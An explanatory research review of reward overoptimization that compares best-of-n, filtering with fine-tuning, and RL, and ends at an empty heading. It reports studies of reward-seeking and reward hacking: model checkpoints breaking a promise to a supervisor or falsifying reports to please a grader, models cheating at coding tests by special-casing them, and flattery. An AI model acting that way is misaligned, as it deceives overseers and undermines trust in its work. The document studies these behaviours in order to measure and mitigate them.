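Graders usually reward good behaviour, so watching a model behave well doesn't reveal whether it is trying to please its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one thing and users or the developer preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The more the copies' behaviour differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preferences, the more reward-seeking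 the model is.

They applied this to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that used RL to improve capabilities, with no safety training. The first tests were about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly over users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The gap changed little when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, so the trend wasn't just due to later checkpoints absorbing documents better. The trend was clear in some tests and weak or uncertain in others.

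In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then received a task it could finish only by breaking the promise.

| | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested it only under that belief would have misjudged the effect of RL. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested models that others had trained to cheat at coding tasks. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the ordinary version. For Kimi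 K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the ordinary one.

The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after RL, and didn't find the effect. The two training runs may differ in ways that matter, such as the variety of tasks. *Physics of RL* gives a mathematical toy model in which reasoning about reward comes to dominate when training is diverse enough, even if it starts out very rare. This happens because a habit that works in one environment is reinforced only there, while reasoning about reward can be reinforced in all of them.

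Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more formal account that breaks down the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL into measurable quantities. The aim is to find the pressures that spread misaligned traits, so that developers can deal with the cause.

The o3 results support a version of davidad's third step, in which RL can strengthen the pursuit of approval itself. But they don't show that filtering would have avoided the problem, because Højmark and colleagues didn't train a second model on answers that the same grader had filtered. Apollo Research's framework doesn't show this either, because it concerns changes during RL.

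Højmark and colleagues used a filter to build a model that they knew would please graders. They told gpt-oss-120b to act on the grader's behalf, kept only the attempts that ended in the grader's preferred action, removed the instruction from the model's reasoning and fine-tuned the model on the result. The model's use of a coding style then changed by 81 percentage points depending on whether it believed the grader or users preferred that style. SFT on filtered examples can therefore teach grader-pleasing when the pool contains many examples of it and the filter selects for them. An ordinary pool would contain far fewer, and a filter can't add any, but repeated rounds of sampling and filtering could let grader-pleasing build up as it does in RL.

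## What have experiments found when one scorer drives all three methods?

One way to test these arguments is to give every method the same preference scorer and measure true quality separately. Several experiments have done this for best-of-n and RL. Testing filtering also requires fine-tuning a model on the answers the scorer selected, because a model trained on good answers won't necessarily produce good answers.

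### Best-of-n and RL in the founding experiment

In the founding experiment, published in 2022, Gao and colleagues trained small proxy scorers on pairs of answers labelled by a larger gold scorer. The label always favoured the answer with the higher gold score. The researchers used 90,000 of the 100,000 labelled pairs for training and the rest for testing. In most runs, a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters generated the answers.

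The researchers fitted one curve to the gold scores from each method. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score is

best-of-n: d × (α − β·d)

RL: d × (α − β·log d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises and β sets how soon it starts to fall. The RL formula can't hold very close to the start, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there.

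Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β), and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. RL peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its gain falls back to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

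Larger proxy scorers had a smaller β. In the best-of-n formula, halving β while keeping α fixed would double the peak gain and quadruple the KL at which it occurs. For example, a peak at 2 nats (best-of-19) would move to 8 nats (best-of-8,100). More training data also helped, although scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to extremal effects, in which strong optimisation produces answers unlike those the scorer learned from. They think regressional effects explain why, from the start, the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score.

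Best-of-n and RL looked more alike at equal proxy scores than at equal KL, but they still differed. RL initially needed a larger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but later reached a higher peak gold score.

A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL. It only limited how far the model moved from its starting point, much as stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings and warn that this result may depend on them. Their gold scorer was itself a reward model, so the experiment couldn't detect any errors it shared with the proxies about what people want.

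### Newer comparisons of best-of-n and RL

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They applied best-of-n and exponential weighting, the ideal form of RL with a KL penalty, to these answers. They didn't train a language model with RL.

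Under both methods, the highest gold score a proxy could reach grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation with best-of-n and 99.1% with exponential weighting. It also fitted well when random noise reversed about a third of the training labels.

Their theory gives an upper limit on the gain in true quality:

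σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL budget and p is the share of all possible answers that are candidates for a given prompt. More optimisation stops helping once K exceeds the term that depends on the data. That term grows slowly, so even with p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only 37% when data is the constraint.

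The close match between the methods supports Buck's view that ideal RL and best-of-n depend on the same relationship between score and quality. But weighting 8,192 sampled answers can't make any of them more than 8,192 times as likely, so the test couldn't include the very rare answers that a real RL run might find. The researchers also used the gold scores to find each peak, and a developer wouldn't have those scores.

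Two papers that did use PPO disagree. *GRAM* (2025) reports that RL exploited learned reward models more than best-of-n did, while *GRAM-R²* (2025) reports similar behaviour under both. Each paper mainly tested a new type of reward model.

A comparison at equal proxy scores also has to use the same scorer throughout. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) tested three scorers with best-of-n up to n = 405. The answers chosen by the standard Bradley-Terry scorer had the highest normalised proxy scores of the three sets but the lowest scores from a 7-billion-parameter gold scorer.

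### AlpacaFarm adds a model trained on the selected answers

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared all three methods in *AlpacaFarm*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 10,000 demonstrations, and crowd workers chose between pairs of its answers to another 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it for best-of-n, PPO with a KL penalty, and one round of expert iteration. In expert iteration, they fine-tuned the model on the best of n answers to each instruction in a new set, so this was a per-prompt filter followed by SFT.

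Crowd workers compared the resulting answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model, on 805 test instructions. Dubois and colleagues also ran a cheaper version that replaced the crowd workers with 13 simulated annotators built from OpenAI models. To imitate human inconsistency, they reversed 25% of the simulated preferences used for training.

| Method | Win rate with human feedback | Win rate in simulation |
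|---|---|---|
| PPO | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| Expert iteration | 45.7% | 41.9% |
| Starting model | 44.3% | 36.7% |
| SFT on the preferred answer in each pair | 37.9% | 36.6% |

The margin on each figure is about 1.7 points, which matches one standard error for 805 instructions. The human result for expert iteration is therefore hard to distinguish from the starting model's, but its gain in simulation is more convincing. Fine-tuning directly on the answers that annotators had preferred didn't help, so the reward model seems to have been useful.

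The researchers also varied how strongly each method optimised the score. With human feedback, they tested PPO after 40, 80 and 200 steps and best-of-n with n = 4, 16 and 128. For both, the win rate rose and then fell as the proxy score increased. Best-of-16 reached 51%, so best-of-1,024 gained nothing from drawing 64 times as many answers. For expert iteration, which trained on winners from best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-128, the win rate levelled off without falling.

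The simulated annotators produced the same pattern. But when the researchers replaced them with a single GPT-4 prompt and no added noise, none of the methods showed a decline, and best-of-1,024 did much better than PPO, the reverse of the human result. The prompt agreed with human judgements 65% of the time, about as often as one person agreed with a majority of others. But its judgements were much more consistent, which made them easier for a reward model to learn. Further tests showed that the reversed labels caused most of the overoptimization in the simulator. An experiment with a very consistent AI judge could therefore make strict selection look safer than it would be with human feedback.

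### Was the filter robust, or too weak to fail?

Expert iteration's flat curve could mean that filtering is more robust to the scorer's errors, or that the filtered model never reached a proxy score high enough for those errors to matter. Dubois and colleagues suggest the second explanation, since expert iteration may have been unable to raise the proxy score effectively.

Answer lengths give some support to their suggestion. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters, those chosen by best-of-128 averaged 680, and those from the model fine-tuned on best-of-128 winners averaged 525. Training therefore reproduced about 61% of the increase in length that selection produced. Human annotators preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, so the scorer had probably learned to favour length. The comparison is rough because the researchers sampled more randomly for best-of-n than for the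 trained models.

Dubois and colleagues also tested Quark, which repeatedly samples a batch of answers and fine-tunes on the highest-scoring group. The scores rose during training, but the final model's simulated win rate was 35.6%, slightly below the starting model's 36.7%. Training on filtered answers can therefore raise the scores without improving the quality of the answers.

To distinguish the two explanations, an experiment would have to compare true quality at equal proxy scores. Equal values of n or KL wouldn't be enough. The researchers would use more rounds of filtering to raise the filtered model's average score on new prompts to the level at which PPO's quality has begun to fall. People would then judge fresh answers from both models without seeing the scores:

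- If the filtered model's answers were better, filtering would be more robust at that score.
- If both models had declined equally, the earlier flat curve would have reflected weak optimisation.
- If the filtered model couldn't reach that score, its robustness there would remain unknown, although this would still limit the harm that filtering could do in practice.

### Repeated filtering can reach high scores

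Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) came closer to this test in *SuperHF* by repeating the filter many times. Their method samples 16 answers to a prompt, keeps the highest-scoring one and takes a training step on it, with a KL term in the loss, before sampling again from the updated model. They compared it with PPO and best-of-16, using 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models.

Starting from an instruction-tuned model, SuperHF scored highest, followed by PPO and then best-of-16. Starting from the base LLaMA model, SuperHF raised the score but PPO didn't. PPO was also harder to tune than SuperHF. In sweeps over training settings, the score rose in 15% of PPO runs and 85% of SuperHF runs. However, SuperHF took about six times as long to train.

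These results show that filtering can be an effective way to raise a proxy score, but that it can also fail. Without the KL term, SuperHF reached its highest scores while its answers became very similar to one another. Mukobi and colleagues saw this collapse in several models, with examples including irrelevant platitudes at the end of every answer and invented claims about working in technical support. With a KL weight of 0.35, SuperHF scored slightly lower but kept nearly all the original variety.

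The scores in these comparisons came from a separate reward model, trained on the half of the preference data not used to train the training scorer. The two models' scores tended to agree, so this check could miss shared errors. For a more independent test, the researchers asked GPT-4 to choose between answers from eight models and used its choices to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess. SuperHF trained from the instruction-tuned model had the highest rating. Both PPO models and SuperHF trained from the base model did much worse relative to the other models than they had on the reward model's scores.

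When training started from the instruction-tuned model, SuperHF had both a higher proxy score and a higher rating than PPO, which favours filtering. But Mukobi and colleagues rated only one version of each model, so they didn't track how quality changed as the proxy score rose. They also used different KL terms for the two methods, and PPO might have done better with more tuning. GPT-4's preferences were also inconsistent. It preferred SuperHF to the Alpaca model, Alpaca to a model fine-tuned on preferred answers, and that model to SuperHF.

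Repeating the filter also makes it more like RL, a point *Llama 2* makes about rejection sampling and PPO. Meta used only rejection sampling until the fourth version of its RL from human feedback, then ran PPO on the resulting model. This sequence doesn't directly compare the two methods.

### Retraining the scorer between rounds

Instead of keeping one scorer throughout, developers can collect new comparisons of the latest model's answers and retrain the scorer. Gao and colleagues used their RL curve to predict the benefit. If the total distance is d and developers split it into k rounds, the final gold score should rise by

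β × d × log k.

The second round adds 0.69βd, while the fourth adds 0.29βd. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same and that the total distance is the sum of the distances covered in each round.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with PPO. They used a 410-million-parameter language model, proxy scorers with 70 or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold scorer. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high KL. Improvements shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

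The most reliable method was to train each new scorer on all the comparisons collected so far and restart the language model from its original fine-tuned version. When each round continued from the latest language model, early damage was hard to undo. In one such setup, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues didn't test filtering, but their result suggests a risk for expert iteration, which often continues from the latest model. If that model has already lost much of its variety, a better scorer may not be enough to repair the damage.

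They also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because an average can hide errors in the highest scores. The difference between the distributions shrank at first but grew again at high KL in every round.

### Can a scorer's test results predict what happens?

A developer would like to know before training how well a scorer will withstand optimisation. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxy scorers with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstood it equally well, regardless of their size or amount of training data. But their scorers all learned from one gold scorer, so the finding may not apply to public reward models, which come from many sources and training methods.

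Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested 14 public reward models on maths problems, where they could check the final answers. They fitted the best-of-n formula to the proxy score and to accuracy, for n up to 1,024, and calculated

γ = area between the two curves / area under the accuracy curve.

A lower γ means the score follows true quality more closely. Across the reward models, γ was strongly related to the results of both best-of-64 and PPO, explaining more than 70% of the variation for PPO. Some of the relationship with best-of-64 is to be expected, because γ is itself calculated from best-of-n results, partly on the same problems. The PPO results and a separate set of Chinese exam questions are stronger evidence.

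Measuring γ for one reward model took more than 500,000 scorings, so Kim and colleagues compared 16 designs for a test that would need less computation. Existing benchmarks predicted the results of best-of-n and PPO poorly. One design tested whether the scorer preferred correct solutions written by people to incorrect ones from a version of GPT-4 without preference training. Its results explained at most about 3% of the variation in γ. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, compared with 407 for step-by-step solutions written by a model, so length alone could make a scorer do well or badly on such a test. Designs that compared several correct and incorrect answers from different language models predicted γ much better, and the best explained up to 94% of the variation.

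A design that predicted γ well wasn't always the best at predicting PPO results. One design explained about 90% of the variation in γ but 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained more than 83% of the variation in PPO results. The choice of RL algorithm and its settings also affect the result. This agrees with the RewardBench 2 finding that a scorer's accuracy predicts its usefulness for best-of-n better than for PPO. Neither group trained models on filtered answers, so it isn't clear which tests would best predict how well a filter works.

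| Study | Scorer | Pool | Selection strength | Measure of true quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 3 million to 3 billion parameters | Answers from GPT-3 models | Best-of-n up to 60,000; PPO | 6-billion-parameter gold scorer | Quality rises, then falls; RL has the higher peak |
| Dubois and colleagues | Trained on 10,000 comparisons | Answers from a 7-billion-parameter model | Best-of-n up to 1,024; one filtering round with n up to 128; PPO | Human preferences | Best-of-n and PPO decline; expert iteration levels off |
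| Mukobi and colleagues | Trained on half of the preference data | New answers after each update | Repeated best-of-16; PPO | GPT-4 preferences | Filtering does best from one starting model but loses ground from another |
| Aouad and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion parameters | 8,192 answers per prompt | Best-of-n up to 8,192; exponential weighting | 70-billion-parameter gold scorer | Peak quality grows at almost the same rate under both |
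| Wolf and colleagues | 70 or 160 million parameters, retrained each round | New answers in each round | Four rounds of PPO | 7-billion-parameter gold scorer | Overoptimization shrinks but remains |
| Kim and colleagues | 14 public reward models | Answers to maths problems | Best-of-n up to 1,024; PPO | Correct final answers | Common benchmarks predict results poorly |

(For RL, the pool means the answers that the model generates during training.)

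### Filtering and RL with an exact verifier

A program that checks answers exactly can show how filtering and RL differ when the scorer makes no errors, although it is not a preference scorer. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on counting problems with one correct number as the answer. One set of models used SFT on correct samples from the original model. The others used GRPO, an RL algorithm that rewards an answer according to how it compares with other answers to the same prompt.

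Both methods used 100 training problems and 19,200 sampled answers in the main matched comparisons. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for each filtered training set but only one for GRPO.

| Training problems | Accuracy after filtering and SFT | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| Problems the original model sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% |

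(The last row uses 73 problems, and GRPO had more samples than the filter.)

The original model scored 67.3%, so one round of filtering barely changed its accuracy. Three rounds with new samples from the latest model raised the last filtered result from 66.9% to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap with GRPO. Chaudhry notes that earlier studies found smaller differences when the filtered samples came from the current model.

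The reward depended only on whether the answer was right, so GRPO's advantage can't come from exploiting a faulty scorer. Some of PPO's lead over expert iteration in *AlpacaFarm* may likewise come from a more effective training method, which makes comparisons like that one harder to interpret. The experiment can't show which method is more robust to scorer errors, because the verifier had no errors to exploit.

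The original model solved 98 of 100 sampled test problems at least once in 64 attempts. GRPO didn't raise that figure, but it made success on a single attempt much more likely. The filtered training sets contained only correct answers, mostly for easier problems. In the mixed set, only 595 of the 7,961 kept answers were for hard problems. After SFT on the filtered sets, accuracy on hard test problems was 23% to 30%, compared with 29% for the original model.

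## What does a model learn from the examples that pass?

In Chaudhry's experiment, every answer that passed the filter was correct, but the models trained on those answers still got about a third of the test problems wrong. A filter determines exactly which examples are in the training set, but fine-tuning only makes the model more likely to produce those examples, and also changes how it responds to prompts outside the set.

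*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) shows that SFT on weighted samples fits a distribution in which each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the source times its weight. A filter gives kept answers a weight of 1 and dropped answers a weight of 0, so a model that fit this distribution exactly would produce only the kept answers, in their original proportions. No choice of weights can add an answer that the source never produces.

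### SFT on kept examples as a lower bound on RL

Let π0(y) be the probability that the source of the data writes answer y, and π(y) the probability that the model in training does. Let R(y) be 1 if the answer passes the filter and 0 if it fails. An RL objective with this reward and no KL penalty is

J = Σ π(y) × R(y),

which is the chance that one of the model's own answers would pass. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that SFT on the kept examples maximises a lower bound on J. The bound itself is older, and RL researchers know it from a method called reward-weighted regression. It takes four steps:

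1. The examples come from π0, not π, so rewrite the sum as J = Σ π0(y) × [π(y)/π0(y)] × R(y). This requires that π0 can produce every answer that π can.
2. For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. The two sides are equal only at u = 1.
3. Setting u = π(y)/π0(y) gives J ≥ Σ π0(y) × R(y) × [1 + log π(y) − log π0(y)].
4. R(y) removes the failed answers, and the answers that pass make up a fraction q of the source. The right-hand side is therefore q × [1 + average of log π(y) − average of log π0(y)], where both averages are over the kept examples.

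Only the average of log π(y) depends on the model in training, and maximising it is what SFT does.

The bound is exact when π equals π0 and loosens as π moves away from π0. Suppose q = 0.1. Before training, J and the bound are both 0.1. Once the model fits the kept answers perfectly, each kept answer is 10 times as likely as before and all of its answers pass, so J is 1. But the bound is only 0.1 × (1 + log 10), or 0.33.

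The two objectives also differ in which models maximise them. Any model that always passes maximises J, even one that repeats a single passing answer. The SFT bound is highest only when the model reproduces all the kept answers in their original proportions, so maximising it preserves their variety.

The derivation doesn't use an answer's true quality. If R comes from a preference scorer's cutoff, a bad answer that scores above the cutoff counts as a success.

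### When the loose bound costs something

The gap between 0.33 and 1 does no harm when the fit is perfect, because SFT still produces a model that always passes. The gap matters when passing depends partly on luck. Qin and Springenberg give an example with two levers. The left lever pays out half the time and the right lever always does. The source pulls each lever equally often. The filter keeps only the pulls that paid out, which discards the information that all the failures came from the left lever. Two thirds of the remaining pulls are of the right lever and one third are of the left, so a model trained on them pulls the left lever a third of the time. It earns 5/6 on average, compared with 3/4 for the source and 1 for a model that always pulls the right lever.

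A language model is in a similar position when it chooses an approach to a problem before it can tell whether the approach will work, so keeping every high-scoring attempt would reward lucky guesses. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) trains cooperating language models by repeated filtering, with a filter changed to address this problem. The method identifies sequences of actions, such as searching and then answering, that reliably earn high rewards, and keeps the best attempt that follows one of them.

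Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by weighting the kept examples. They choose a third distribution h, usually a slightly older copy of the model in training, and apply the inequality to π(y)/h(y) instead of π(y)/π0(y). This gives SFT with each example weighted by h(y)/π0(y). Examples that the model has become more likely to produce get more weight, and the bound becomes exact as h approaches π.

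In the lever game, a model that already pulls right two thirds of the time gives right pulls a weight of 4/3 and left pulls 2/3. Fitting the weighted examples raises the share of right pulls from 67% to 80%, and repeating the step moves it toward 100%. A second round of filtering, with new pulls from the updated model, would also give 80%. Weighting the old samples therefore has the effect of a new round without new samples, but it can't add an answer that the old samples lack.

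Large weights make training unstable, because a few examples can dominate it. Qin and Springenberg therefore clip or smooth them. They tested the method on 1,000 carefully selected reasoning examples, using a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters:

| | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| Plain SFT | 56.7% | 94.4% | 60.6% |
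| Importance-weighted SFT | 66.7% | 94.8% | 64.1% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 10-point gain is three more correct answers. The weights were also approximate, because the researchers didn't have the probabilities from the Gemini model that wrote the reasoning and used the starting model's instead.

Results on simulated robots were more mixed. The researchers kept the top 10% of recorded attempts by total reward. On a walking task with varied data, plain SFT scored 58.8, sampling the better attempts more often raised this to 66.2, and adding importance weights raised it to 75.8. On two other tasks, most of the gain came from the sampling. With data from expert controllers, neither change helped much. On a simulated kitchen task, discarding data hurt performance. Training from scratch on the top 5% of attempts scored 28.9, compared with 62.5 for training on all of them. Pretraining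 on other attempts and adding both kinds of weighting raised the filtered score to 61.8.

Other groups have had less success with importance weights. In *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved 5.13% of the MATH 500 problems after importance-weighted SFT and 8.65% after plain SFT. That paper proposes weighting examples by the model's own probability of writing them. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) write in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that this weighting makes the bound tighter than plain SFT's but can also create a feedback loop, in which the model concentrates on fewer and fewer examples. Compared with plain SFT, it raised average maths accuracy from 16.7% to 27.8% in their tests with 10,000 examples, but lowered medical accuracy from 33.4% to 29.2%. Adding a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point gave 28.8% in maths and 42.0%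 in medicine.

### Penalties and fresh samples

Unlike RL, plain filtering doesn't directly penalize bad answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the kept examples raises their probability, which makes dropped answers less likely only indirectly, because probabilities must add up to 1. RL also directly lowers the probability of answers that score badly.

A developer can't simply add the dropped examples to SFT with a minus sign. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) explains that log π(y) falls without limit as the probability of a bad answer y approaches zero, so training can keep improving the objective on a single bad answer while it damages the rest of the model. RL on fresh samples avoids this because a model rarely writes an answer that has become improbable, so training rarely penalizes that answer again.

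Their method copies this effect on stored data. It multiplies the penalty for a bad answer by π(y)/π0(y), capped at 1, so the penalty shrinks as the answer becomes rarer. Good answers receive the ordinary SFT update. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on stored answers to school maths problems, the uncapped penalty caused a large drop in accuracy and PPO stopped improving, while their method kept improving.

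Penalizing low-scoring answers would add another way for a preference scorer's errors to do harm. If the scorer underrates a good answer, filtering only removes it from the training data, but a penalty would train the model to avoid it.

Filtering also lacks fresh samples from the changed model. Le Roux and colleagues point out that training only on good answers keeps the model close to the source of the data, which limits progress until the developer samples again. The limit is greatest on hard problems, since the source may have solved few of them.

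### Five rounds of the same filter

Repeated rounds of sampling and filtering can make selection very strong. Suppose that each round keeps the top 10% of the model's own answers to a prompt and that SFT fits them exactly. After one round, the model writes only answers from the original top 10%. The second round keeps the best tenth of those, which is the original top 1%. After five rounds, only the top 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, of the original answers remain. Each is 100,000 times as likely as it was at the start, and the KL divergence from the original model is 5 × log 10, or 11.5 nats. Best-of-n would need n to be about 270,000 to reach the same divergence.

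Filtering in rounds also takes far fewer samples than filtering once. With five rounds of 100,000 samples each, a developer draws 500,000 answers in total to obtain 10,000 from the original top 0.001%. With a single filter, the developer would have to draw a billion to obtain the same number.

The scorer's errors accumulate too. In the earlier example where quality and error have equal variance, the scorer overrates the top 10% by 1.24 on average. After five exact rounds, the average overrating is 3.17. The defect that began in 1% of examples would appear in 99% of the kept answers after three rounds.

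The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- SFT reproduces the kept answers exactly, without learning anything more general from them.
- The scorer stays the same, and its scores have no ties near the cutoffs.
- The cutoff applies to answers to the same prompt. A pool-wide cutoff would also drop whole prompts, but the developer can ask them again in the next round.
- Each pool is large enough to represent the model's full range of answers.

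When answers are scored only as right or wrong, all right answers tie. If the model exactly matched the distribution of passing answers after one round, all its answers would be right, and further rounds would change nothing.

The assumption of an exact fit is the least realistic. A network learns patterns from the kept answers, such as a longer format or a more confident tone, and applies them to new text. If the kept answers are longer than average, the next pool may contain some that are longer than any in the first. Whether this makes the selection weaker or stronger depends on how much variety the model retains. Suppose that scores start as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and compare three ways in which SFT might generalise:

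| How the model fits the top 10% | Average score after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 1.75 | 2.67 | 4.48 |
| As a bell curve with the kept answers' narrower spread | 1.75 | 2.48 | 2.95 |
| As a bell curve with the original spread | 1.75 | 3.51 | 8.77 |

In the middle row, the answers become so alike that later rounds have little to select from. Mukobi and colleagues saw a similar loss of variety when they repeated a filter without a KL term. In the last row, the model learns to raise the scores of all its answers while keeping them varied. After five rounds, the average score is one that the original model would reach about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. A filter can select only answers already in its pool, but the model that supplies the next pool isn't limited to those answers, and the density cap of 1/q per round doesn't apply to it.

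### What repeated filtering has achieved

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tested a form of expert iteration called ReST-EM on Google's PaLM 2 models, keeping only the correct solutions to maths and coding problems. The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between two steps. In ReST-EM, one step reweights the model's samples by reward and the other fits the model to them.

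Models that learned from their own correct solutions improved more than models trained on solutions written by people. Several rounds of this training helped more than one, but the gains shrank after a couple of rounds. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since there were only 7,500 training problems in maths and 2,342 in coding. The scorer marked each answer right or wrong, so a model that fit the passing solutions exactly would have given only correct answers to those problems, and a second round of filtering would have removed none of them. The later gains must have come from imperfect fitting or from generalisation, for example to problems the first model had never solved.

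Fine-tuning the original model in every round gave about the same results on the target tasks as continuing from the latest model, but much better results on other tasks. Wolf and colleagues likewise found restarting from the original model more reliable in their four rounds of PPO.

ReST-EM developed from an earlier method, ReST, which filters one pool of answers several times, raising the score threshold each time, before it samples again. If the model fit the filtered answers exactly, this would select the same range of answers as new rounds of sampling, but the pool soon runs out of examples. For example, cutting a pool of 100,000 answers to its top tenth five times in a row leaves one answer.

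A model's answers can stay varied through repeated rounds of self-training. *ReST-RL* (2025) describes a variant that combines this kind of self-training with GRPO. The model trained this way gave answers about as varied as the base model's, and more varied than those of a model trained with GRPO alone, as measured by the overlap among each model's outputs.

### What passes without a score

A filter checks only what its scorer measures, but SFT trains the model on the whole example. When Singh and colleagues gave a model the correct answer and asked it to write out the reasoning, many more solutions reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. A check of the final answer would pass them, and the model would learn the wrong reasoning too.

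Azarbal, vgillioz and turntrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested whether a bad habit can survive a filter that removes every example of it. They used coding problems that came with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only if it treated the wrong case as a special exception, which the researchers counted as gaming the tests. The experiment had three steps:

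1. GPT-4o-mini wrote answers under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests, even by special-casing, or go unrewarded. It gamed the tests in 28% of its answers.
2. For each problem, the researchers sampled 10 answers and kept an honest one if there was one. An AI judge checked the answers. The researchers then searched them by hand and removed two or three that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
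3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples, with the system prompt removed.

Training on honest answers with the system prompt removed made the model game the tests significantly more often than the original model did on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the system prompt in, training on the same answers made gaming less common.

The filter judged only the final code, and the researchers think the cause lies in the reasoning that came before it. In that reasoning, the model mentioned a test case in half of the kept answers, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noticed that a test was wrong in 20%. With the system prompt removed, the model learned to think about the tests without being asked.

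They also trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Gaming rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had gamed the tests often to begin with. But in every model, removing the system prompt led to more gaming than leaving it in, so the effect can't depend entirely on hidden signals that pass only between copies of the same model.

### Do the reasoning traces explain it?

Readers of the post questioned this explanation. In a random sample of 10 kept answers, the researchers found the reasoning suspicious in two, borderline in one and innocent in seven. Several commenters proposed training on the code alone to test whether the reasoning was responsible. Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable, but the study didn't include it, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

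Another objection was that if a filter drops the problems that often lead to gaming, the remaining reasoning about tests may be the closest thing to gaming that the other problems allow. Sampling 10 answers to each problem reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because even a problem that often leads to gaming usually produces at least one honest answer.

Undetected gaming seems unlikely to explain the effect, though one commenter suspected that the judge had missed some. The set was small enough for the researchers to search by hand, and they had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.

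The most dramatic comparison in the post is weaker than it looks because only one of the two training sets included the system prompt that asked for gaming. Training on honest answers without that prompt produced nearly as much gaming as training on answers that all gamed the tests with the prompt left in. But with the prompt left in, the model could learn to game the tests only when told to. In a fairer comparison, with the prompt removed from both sets, training on the gamed answers produced more gaming.

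Developers already knew that training a model on answers written under a special prompt, with the prompt removed, can teach it to show the prompted behaviour without the prompt. Højmark and colleagues used this to build their grader-pleasing model, but they kept the examples that showed the behaviour. Azarbal and colleagues removed those examples, and the behaviour still became more common. They tested only one coding task and don't believe the effect explains why current leading models game tests. Still, a developer who uses a special prompt to improve a pool of answers and then deletes the prompt could pass on side effects that scoring the final answers would not detect.

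Developers can also use this effect to their advantage. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reverses the change of prompt. The model writes answers under a prompt that discourages bad behaviour, then is trained on them with a prompt that permits it. This reduced several kinds of gaming, including writing special-case code to pass incorrect tests and flattering the user.

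### A few bad examples before RL

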